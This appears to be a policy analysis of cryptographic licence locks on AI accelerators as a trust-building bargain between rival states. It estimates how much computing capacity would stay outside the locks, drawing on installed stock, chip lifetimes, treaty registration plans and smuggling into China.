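# Computing capacity outside the locks on frontier AI chips

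## What a chip lock covers and what it leaves out

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. AI companies train and run their most capable models on clusters of many thousands of these chips, so a country's stock of accelerators does much to determine what it can do with AI. A chip lock stops or limits an accelerator unless the chip holds a valid cryptographic licence, which has to be renewed periodically. In American policy debates, the main use for chip locks is export control, where the seller's government wants some hold over smuggled chips. More unusually, a state could fit locks to its own chips and give the keys to a rival.

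The arrangement is meant to address a problem of trust. Suppose one state leads in AI by a wide margin and promises its rival, for instance, that it will not train a system above an agreed size. The rival has little reason to believe this, because the further ahead the leader gets, the more it gains by breaking its word and the less the rival can do in response. If the rival holds the licence keys, it can respond at any time by refusing to renew the licences, which stops the leader's fleet. The leader would then lose the chips that made breaking the promise attractive. How much that loss hurts the leader depends on how much unlocked computing capacity it has.

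### How a licence lock works

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published an early design. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module ties the chip's operation to a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as a software company renews a product licence. Filled in with standard cryptographic practice, the cycle runs as follows:

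1. The manufacturer builds the security module into the chip or its package, gives it a unique identity, and stores in it a public key. The key-holder keeps the matching private key.
2. The key-holder writes a short licence that names one chip and sets a limit on its use, then signs the licence with the private key.
3. The module checks the signature against the stored public key, checks that the licence names this chip, and checks that the chip's firmware is current. A forged licence, or one for another chip, fails.
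4. The chip runs, and the module tracks how much of the licence remains. The limit can be an expiry date, which requires a clock the owner cannot reset, or an amount of work, which requires a counter that only moves one way.
5. Before the limit arrives, the owner requests a new licence and the key-holder decides whether to sign one.
6. If no valid licence arrives in time, the module blocks the chip from operating. A milder version would slow it down.

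In the last step, the chip shuts off by default, so the key-holder never has to send a shutdown command and the owner gains nothing by disconnecting the data centre from the network. A chip with three weeks left on its licence can still work for three weeks after the key-holder decides to refuse renewal. Short licences shrink that delay, but they also mean that a lost connection or a clerical mistake can idle a working data centre.

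Much of this already exists in some form. CNAS points to the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms block unauthorised applications, and to Google's remote checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. These mechanisms don't yet offer enough resistance to a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop that resistance, and it distinguished two levels of protection. A tamper-evident chip permanently records any interference, which is enough where inspectors visit from time to time. A tamper-proof chip resists the interference itself, which makes visits less necessary. A state that has accepted a rival's lock owns the buildings, employs the technicians and can take as long as it likes, so it is among the hardest attackers to defend against in the range that CNAS considers.

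### A lock that two rivals can both accept

When a lock is used between rivals, each side also has to believe that the other has not planted a weakness in the device, a problem that export control mostly avoids. Aarne and Petrie (2025) address this problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They propose a device called the flexHEG, which pairs the accelerator with a guarantee processor that can make verifiable claims about what the accelerator has done and will do. A secure enclosure surrounds the electronics and disables the device if someone tampers with it. The guarantee processor could also implement an operating licence.

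Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security modules would satisfy a suspicious government, since chip companies rush products to market and plan for weaker attackers. They see more promise in an open design whose engineers have to justify every choice to the other side. If the two blocs cannot cooperate even that much, each could supply its own security processor, built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. One bloc's enclosure could also sit inside the other's. On their illustrative figures, the duplication might raise the overhead from about 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

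They also like the idea of each bloc building the enclosure for the other's chips, but advise against doing the same for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in the licence mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. That worry is greater in the bargain, where the leader deliberately gives its rival a power to restrict chips. Good engineering can limit the rival to withholding licences, but the rival could still withhold them without cause, so the leader would want some other protection, perhaps a lock of its own on the rival's chips.

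A chip that leaves the factory with a lock that does not work is an unlocked chip, whatever the register lists it as. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, such as one in a thousand. If *n* devices are bad and the sampling rate is *p*, the chance of drawing at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a thousand, that is about 10% for 100 bad devices, 63% for 1,000 and better than 99.9% for 10,000, assuming the test detects every bad device in the sample. So sampling would miss a handful of compromised chips but would very probably catch a batch large enough to rebuild a fleet. Aarne and Petrie note, however, that even one compromised device may be enough to carry a powerful trained model out of the locked system.

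### What exists at the end of 2026

No such bargain is in force, and Nvidia says its chips have no lock that could serve one. Its clearest statement came in August 2025, after Beijing complained about the H20, an accelerator Nvidia modified for the Chinese market. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China accused the company of building kill switches and extensive tracking functions into its accelerators. Chinese regulators also summoned Nvidia executives over "tracking and positioning" capabilities in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied all the accusations. It later told Reuters that no feature of its chips lets Nvidia or any remote actor disable them, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

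The company also argued that nobody should build such a feature. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access in which researchers soon found basic flaws. Part of this argument doesn't apply to the bargain, because it concerns controls that work without the owner's knowledge or consent, and the leading state would accept its lock openly and for a reason. The objection to single points of failure does apply. A stolen signing key could let the leader write its own licences, and a flaw common to every module could let an outsider stop a national fleet. There is also a political risk, since in the H20 affair a government summoned the seller merely on suspicion of foreign control.

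Nvidia sells a tool that checks where a chip is, whereas a lock would control whether the chip runs. The two are easy to confuse because both are called chip security and could rely on similar hardware. Nvidia's product, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control bureau. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. At the time, it covered a little over 100,000 data-centre chips. When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software, it described the software as read-only, with no ability to change a chip's configuration or operation, so a chip found in the wrong country keeps working there.

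American legislation is moving in the same direction and has about the same limits. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version, as quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify whether someone has diverted the chip. Software, firmware, hardware and physical measures qualify, as do periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that periodic visits give a cheat time to move things and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The objection seems right where Commerce accepts audits alone.

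ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill does not compel manufacturers to fit location tracking or remote shutdown. The bill is also light in the spending it would require from future appropriations, which the Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), put at $12 million through 2031. The Semiconductor Industry Association nonetheless called its tracking provisions "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says the company's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, but the representatives put nothing in writing.

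By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Even if the chip bill becomes law unchanged, it will do little for the bargain directly. The bargain needs locks on chips that stay in the United States, but the bill covers chips that leave. The bill also has the American government do the verification, whereas the bargain requires a rival to hold the keys. The bill would help indirectly, through registers and practical experience with security hardware.

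### Residual compute

The locked fleet consists of all the chips that carry a working lock under the agreement. Residual compute is all the capacity usable for AI that lies outside it. It comes in several sorts:

- accelerators made or sold before the agreement required locks, apart from any that engineers manage to retrofit
- accelerators that nobody has counted
- consumer graphics cards
- supercomputers and ordinary server processors
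- custom AI chips, and chips that fall below the legal definition of an accelerator

Any of these chips may be spread across many small sites, and counting them does not show whether their owner can combine them to train one model.

Aarne and Petrie treat tampering and stockpiles of unlocked chips as the two main ways to defeat their system. They add that unlocked chips don't matter to an agreement that only covers what happens on certain named machines, but do matter to one that covers conduct on any machine. For example, if the leader promises not to train a certain kind of model, training it on an unlocked chip still breaks the promise.

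### Measuring it

Chips differ so much that analysts count arithmetic operations instead of chips. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind neural networks perform, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Hardware speed can be measured in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100, about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. One H100e running at full speed for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Real training runs lose some of the hardware's time to moving data and waiting, so the examples below assume that 40% of peak speed is useful.

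Training and inference put different demands on a stock of chips. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and needs a certain total of FLOP. A smaller cluster can reach the same total by running for longer, provided the machines have enough memory and can exchange results fast enough. Inference runs the finished model, so the natural measure is a rate, based on how many copies can work at once and how quickly. A stock of chips too small to train a model in a reasonable time may still run a great many copies of one that already exists.

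### Two tests

Whether a residual of, say, 400,000 H100e is large or small depends on what it is compared with. Two comparisons matter for the bargain.

The relative test compares the leader's residual with the rival's fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has 75 units of compute and the rival has 15, and that 5% of the leader's compute, or 3.75 units, lies outside the locks. If the leader breaks its promise, the rival stops renewing licences and the leader's other 71.25 units stop working. The leader falls from five times its rival's compute to a quarter of it, which is a heavy penalty but well short of total disarmament.

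In general, the ratio after the locks engage is the residual share multiplied by the leader's original advantage. With an advantage of five, each percentage point of residual equals 5% of the rival's fleet, and the two sides are equal at a residual of 20%. With an advantage of ten, they would be equal at 10%. So the states furthest ahead, which have the most to offer in such a bargain, also have to account for their chips most strictly.

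The rival's fleet can also change, for example through trade policy. Licensing records released in November 2026 showed that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of the H200, the chip at the centre of the policy. If such chips had arrived, the same American residual would have counted for less in the relative test. If the rival in the example had 20 units instead of 15, the leader's 3.75 would equal less than a fifth of the rival's fleet.

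The absolute test compares the residual with the compute that a dangerous capability needs, regardless of the rival's fleet. The example assumes that a model able to do serious harm takes 10^27 FLOP to train and that one unit is 100,000 H100e. The FLOP figure is a placeholder, since there is no established number and better methods lower the requirement over time. The table gives the results of both tests for several residual shares, on the generous assumption that the leader can use all its unlocked chips for one training run.

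| Share of leader's compute outside the locks | Residual | Relative test: share of rival's 15 units | Absolute test: days to reach 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.75 units (75,000 H100e) | 5% | 386 |
| 5% | 3.75 units (375,000 H100e) | 25% | 77 |
| 10% | 7.5 units (750,000 H100e) | 50% | 39 |
| 20% | 15 units (1.5 million H100e) | 100% | 19 |

In the 5% row, the leader loses badly on the relative test, but the absolute test shows that it can still train the dangerous model in eleven weeks. Which result matters more to the rival depends on what the capability does. If AI power depends mostly on having more and better systems than the other side, a leader outnumbered four to one is close to defeat. But if a single model could find a way into the rival's military networks, the rival's larger fleet of chips matters only so far as it helps with defence.

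Aarne and Petrie take a position close to the relative view. They expect small amounts of unregistered compute to survive any system of oversight, and they argue that this is tolerable because whoever has more compute will have stronger models and can use them to build countermeasures. That is plausible when the unlocked chips belong to a criminal group and the large fleets belong to governments that want to stop it. In the bargain, however, the party that breaks the promise is the one that had the largest fleet. Once its locks engage, the argument works only if the rival's fleet exceeds the residual by enough to keep the rival's defences ahead, which is reasonable to hope for if the residual is 5% but not if it is 20%.

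After its licences lapse, the leader still has every model it trained on the locked fleet and can run them on unlocked chips. If one copy of a model occupied eight H100s, the 375,000 H100e in the example could run about 47,000 copies at once without any new training. The leader can also keep using the locked chips until the current licences expire. If licences last 30 days and the refusal comes on the first day, it keeps all 75 units for 30 more days, which is as much computing as its 3.75 unlocked units could deliver in 600 days. A rival that counted only the unlocked chips would miss that final month, and a leader planning a breach would probably plan to use it.

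After that month, the unlocked chips are the only computing capacity the leader has left. Until then they are a tiny share of the national total, and few people in either government have much reason to measure them carefully. But the bargain requires measuring them before that month, as a separate fleet that could run whatever models the leader loaded onto it.

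## Accelerators sold before the agreement

When an agreement takes effect, all the chips the leader already owns could count as residual compute, the capacity outside the locks. Nvidia says its chips contain nothing that would let anyone disable them remotely, so the rival's keys would not work on them. The leader could add locks to these chips, give them up, or wait for new, locked chips to outnumber them. In each case, the rival first needs to know how many old chips the leader has and where they are.

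In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a detailed plan for finding chips sold before an agreement. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervises those between 10^22 and 10^24. The treaty binds both powers equally and relies on inspectors at first, whereas the lock bargain mainly binds the leader. Under either, millions of chips have already gone to customers, and neither government would trust the other's list of them.

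### How the draft treaty would find existing chips

Each government would first search its own territory. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A company that bought a thousand accelerators but reported none could expect an inspection. Officials would also interview data-centre technicians, protect whistleblowers, and offer money or cheap electricity to owners who bring their chips in.

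The other government then has to check that the search was honest, and it has fewer tools. It can inspect a sample of the sales records, interview some of the people involved, and look for heavy electricity use. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Aluminium smelters need comparable power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every smelter to confirm that it is still one.

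These methods work much better on large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Below that, the rival depends mostly on records and witnesses inside the leader's jurisdiction. The paper also notes that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, the search for old chips only has to happen once, when the agreement begins.

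The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size | Deadline for registration | Time for a cluster of exactly this size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 H100e | Year 2 | 731 days |

The training times, which come from the same appendix and assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, roughly match the deadlines. An undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100e would need about 12 days to complete a prohibited run, and the authorities have 10 days to find it. The match holds only for a cluster working alone and a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

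On the first day, inspectors would go to the largest data centres, which could keep running while the inspectors set up monitoring and made sure no chips left. By Day 100, the authorities would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e into secured facilities, and international inspectors would accompany every major transfer. The draft is inconsistent about the last stage. Article V gives each party 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. The longer period seems more realistic because Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters below 100 H100e to be hard to find.

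The early stages would still cover much of the compute, because a few sites hold so much of it. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer, which the research organisation compiles largely from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Epoch has no power to enter buildings or demand sales records, so two cooperating governments should do considerably better. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged search has the weakness of giving a state more opportunities to hide chips. This weakness is serious in the lock bargain, because the leader has the most chips and searches its own territory.

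### Why the line is at 16 H100-equivalents

The draft requires registration and monitoring for any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100 equivalents (H100e). Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, have more than 25 gigabits a second of bandwidth between machines, or work together over a network. The threshold equals 253,440 of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

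Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 H100s mainly because of what such a cluster can train. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins, in about a week. Reaching the prohibited 10^24 would take two years, which would leave a long time for others to notice a secret project. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not reach the threshold.

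A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably find clusters of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. They call their thresholds best guesses and say the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100e. They also propose a ban on research that makes training more efficient, because at the historical rate of improvement the threshold would otherwise have to fall by a factor of three every year. A later paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), recommends adding a limit on memory.

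A line of this kind has a drawback for the lock bargain that is easier to accept under the MIRI draft. The rival agrees to leave chips below the line outside the locked fleet, and after a breach the leader could use all of them. The rival would therefore have to include an estimate of their total in the residual, even though no individual owner had done anything wrong.

### The size and age of the installed stock

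Epoch AI estimates the world's stock from chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. It converts each chip to H100e by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, although the H100e is defined by 16-bit speed. The *AI Chip Sales* documentation explains that this choice rarely matters, because speed usually doubles when the bit length halves.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Chips take time to install, so between 12 and 16 million H100e were probably running at that point. Growth then slowed slightly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the compute capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9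 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown at a similar rate since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch's figures imply that sales had reached about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. Multiplying by 2.6 gives roughly 31 million a year later, and the approximate ages follow by subtraction:

| When the chips were sold | Millions of H100e | Share of the mid-2026 stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
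| Before 2025 | 7 | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | 5 | 17% |
| Second half of 2025 | 8 | 26% |
| First half of 2026 | 11 | 36% |

These numbers are rough, because most of Epoch's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two and its sales data cover only the five largest designers. But the stock is clearly young, with about 60% of it less than a year old. Starting the agreement a year later would therefore leave far more compute unlocked, and nearly all of the extra compute would be in new chips with most of their working lives left.

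The split by generation is similar. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, launched in late 2022 and replaced the A100 during 2023. Its successor, Blackwell, reached large volumes in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied 50% of the stock's peak computing speed. They supplied about 73% of its estimated capacity to run AI agents, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which used Epoch's data (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Google's TPU v7, another recent chip, supplied a further 14%.

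The gap between 50% and 73% arises because running agents depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips, which improved faster than arithmetic speed. In Epoch's model, one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, has eight times the agent capacity of a Hopper-generation H200. The model may overstate this advantage, since a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput in a test with the AI model Kimi K3. Still, a leader that broke the agreement would probably begin by running models it already had, and a count in H100e understates the newest unlocked chips' capacity for that work.

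Concentrated ownership makes the chips easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of that to Google's own TPUs. An auditor with access to these five companies' purchasing and asset records could account for most of the American stock, leaving aside chips that the count misses.

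Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about 1.1 million H100e, not counting smuggled chips or computing that they rent abroad. If the five American companies represent the leader and the Chinese companies represent the rival, the leader has about thirteen times as much computing capacity. If 8% of the leader's old stock stayed unlocked, it would match the rival's entire fleet. Ownership is an imperfect guide to control in a crisis, because some American-owned chips are in other countries.

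### What to do with a chip that has no lock

**Retrofitting a lock.** The cheapest retrofit would be a firmware update that uses the security features already on many chips. Scher and colleagues think such updates could support location tracking and some checks on use, but don't expect them to withstand a determined state. That rules them out for the agreement, because the lock would have to stop the state that owns the chip. A stronger retrofit would add new security hardware to the board or server, which engineers would have to design for each major product line.

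Scher and colleagues, drawing on work by CNAS, estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand competent state attackers who would face serious consequences if caught. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the authorities were already tracking them. The whole programme might therefore take three to seven years, although less secure mechanisms could be ready in months.

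The rival could check the retrofits by comparing serial numbers with the register and letting the licences lapse on a random sample of retrofitted chips to see whether they stop. Retrofits are harder to supervise than locks on new chips, which inspectors can watch being installed in a few factories. The rival would have to watch retrofits in data centres all over the leader's territory, or the leader would have to ship its chips to a few shared workshops and lose the use of them in the meantime.

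Engineers could leave the chip unaltered and put a tamper-responding enclosure around the whole server, with a licensed controller inside that governs its power or network connection. This applies Aarne and Petrie's secure enclosure to older hardware, and one design could serve several kinds of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether security measures outside the chip can cover every case. Existing racks may also lack the room the enclosure needs for cooling and cables. The timetable for hardware retrofits is probably the best guide to how long this would take.

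The rival would check enclosures by inspecting their seals. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains more than 23,000 seals worldwide. A million chips in eight-chip servers would need 125,000 enclosures, more than five times the IAEA's number of seals. Sealing whole racks would reduce the number of enclosures, but each repair would then expose more chips.

**Putting the chips in monitored sites** is the quickest option, and the MIRI draft relies mainly on it. The largest data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Inspectors would have continuous access, aided by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of declared jobs to check that the owner had described them truthfully. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and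 the inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips.

The rival would learn of a breach quickly through inspection, perhaps within hours, but the leader could expel the inspectors and carry on computing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that complete shutdown remains reliable as a last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. In the lock bargain, however, the operator answers to the leader. Scher and colleagues argue instead that chips in a few known places are easier to watch and to strike in a crisis. A threat to bomb data centres might deter a small country, but it is much less credible between two nuclear powers. So the rival should normally count a monitored chip as residual compute, unless the chip also has a lock or is in a country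 that the leader does not control.

The MIRI draft also allows inspectors to restrict the network links between chips, so that the chips can run finished models but cannot easily train new ones. This would help under a treaty that aims to prevent training, but it would be less useful under the bargain, because the leader could still run its existing models.

**Buying the chips back or destroying them.** Destruction is the only remedy that cannot fail later. It requires a legal power to take private property, and in the United States the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. At the 2025 price implied by the MIRI draft, about $31,000 for each H100, a million of them would cost $31 billion. That is about 3% of annual AI investment, which Epoch AI estimates was running at roughly $1 trillion a year in 2026. Owners might demand more while computing is scarce. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay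 up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor.

Destroying the chips is quick, so the schedule would depend mostly on transport and negotiation. Destruction is also simpler to verify than any other remedy. Inspectors match each chip's serial number to the register, watch the destruction and sign a certificate. Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until that certificate exists, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Without this rule, a repair shop could bring a written-off chip back into service.

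A leader is unlikely to scrap new Blackwell chips, but it might agree to give up its older ones. Accelerators other than Blackwell and TPU v7 supplied about 13% of the world's agent capacity in mid-2026, so destroying Hopper chips and their predecessors would reduce the leader's day-to-day service relatively little. It would reduce the leader's ability to train by more, because the older chips' share of raw arithmetic speed is larger than their share of agent capacity. The leader would keep its newest chips, for which a retrofit or an enclosure is most worth the expense.

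### How long accelerators last

If nobody deals with the old chips, the computing capacity outside the locks falls only as they wear out. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last only a few years. Epoch AI is more cautious. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. The earliest H100s are only about four years old, so nobody has yet seen how they perform after eight years.

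The best-known public evidence on failures is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults affected a different chip and faults continued at the same rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault within a year.

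Technicians can restart or repair some chips after an interruption, so for these causes 9% is better read as a high estimate of permanent losses than as a typical one. The data also come from one heavily used cluster of fairly new chips, and failures may become more common as the hardware ages. Meta still kept the job productive more than 90% of the time. An ageing fleet of unlocked chips would also lose time to faults, but it could still train a model.

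Frequent faults are a bigger problem for enclosures. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have about four GPU or memory faults a day. If technicians had to open an enclosure for even half of those faults, the rival would need inspectors on site every day to watch the repairs and reseal the servers.

Owners also retire chips that still work, usually because newer ones do more with the same electricity. This reduces the stock in commercial use but not the residual, because a chip in a warehouse can go back into a server. After a breach, a leader that had lost most of its computing would care much less about the cost of electricity. An estimate for an agreement should therefore count a chip as gone only when it no longer works or inspectors have seen it destroyed.

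### Waiting for new chips to outnumber the old

Suppose every new chip has a lock from the first day and the old ones stay unlocked. Let the total stock multiply by *k* each year and a fraction *s* of the old chips survive each year. After *t* years, the total stock is *k*^*t* times its starting size, and a fraction *s*^*t* of the old chips survive. The share of the total without locks is therefore (*s*/*k*)^*t*.

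If the stock doubles every year and 90% of old chips survive each year, the unlocked share after three years is (0.9/2)^3, or about 9%. The share falls mainly because the leader buys so many new chips. After three years, 0.9^3, or 73%, of the old chips are still running, so they retain the same fraction of their original computing capacity.

The relative and absolute tests therefore give very different results. In relative terms, the leader is much more dependent on its locks after three years, since a breach would deprive it of 91% of its compute. But if the leader has thirteen times the rival's compute and both fleets double every year, the remaining 9% would still be slightly larger than the rival's entire fleet. It would fall below the rival's fleet a little after the third year. If both fleets instead grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, the recent rate, the unlocked share would fall to 4%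 in three years and be about half the size of the rival's fleet.

Waiting achieves very little in absolute terms. The five American companies owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 73% of that is more than 10 million. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform the 10^27 FLOP used earlier as a placeholder for a dangerous model in about three days. Scher and colleagues raise the same objection to plans that monitor only new chips, since a great many old chips would remain even if they became a small portion of the total.

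A different survival rate would not make the plan work. If only 80% of old chips survived each year, about half would still work after three years, and their share would be 6% instead of 9%.

### If the agreement also stops new production

An agreement might also limit chipmaking. The MIRI draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor, and it would let the coalition's leaders cap the world's annual output. Scher and colleagues also considered having governments dismantle both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They argue that a country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected that option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI systems and because they believe that monitoring can work.

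A production halt that leaves the existing chips in place has a very different effect on the ageing sum. With no new chips, the total stock shrinks at the same rate as the old stock, so *k* equals *s* and the unlocked share stays at 100%. The table shows the results for several growth rates, with 90% of chips surviving each year:

| Growth of the total stock | Unlocked share after 3 years | Unlocked share after 5 years |
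| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 times a year | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2 times a year | 9% | 2% |
| No growth, replacements only | 73% | 59% |
| No new chips | 100% | 100% |

In every row, 73% of the old chips still work after three years and 59% after five. If 90% survive each year, half would still work after six and a half years. A halt does not make the chips fail sooner and might make them last longer, since owners who cannot buy replacements have more reason to repair them.

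A halt limits what the leader can do after a breach, because the leader cannot quickly buy more chips, and it stops unlocked chips from accumulating during negotiations. But it also cuts off the new locked chips that would have made the leader dependent on the rival's licences. The locks would then constrain the leader only to the extent that engineers had retrofitted or enclosed its existing chips, and a retrofit that can withstand attack by a state may take three to seven years. If an agreement includes a halt, the rival would therefore have good reason to insist that the leader destroy or hand over much of its old stock at the start.

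## Accelerators missing from the count

Retrofits, monitored sites and destruction all start from a register of existing chips, so they do nothing about chips the register omits. Nobody can count those chips directly, but two sources can help us guess how many there are. One is the record of chips diverted despite American export controls. The other is a forecast of how much hardware a government could hide from inspectors under a treaty.

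### Smuggled chips in China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of all the compute in China. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would have been smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

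Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways and blended the results. One estimate starts from court cases and news reports about chips that left the legitimate supply chain in 2024 and 2025. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. In one, American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly recent models and equal about 111,000 H100e.

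Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers there, although other passages suggest that at least half the total went there. Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing Megaspeed chips may have arrived. The model also discounts all the reports by about 20% for inaccuracy. It then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch AI puts that share at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, a judgement based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

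A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro hardware, half of the missing Megaspeed chips, and everything in the smaller cases reached China. That makes 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the discount. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, while 80% gives 190,000 and 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI's own result from this method is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection could account for almost the whole range.

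The other estimate starts from the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of sellers, somewhere between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each handles in a year, which could be a few hundred or 12,000. It adds an allowance for chips that bypass the market. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they share some of the same cases. Epoch AI also can't tell how many of the chips that reporters found on sale came from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

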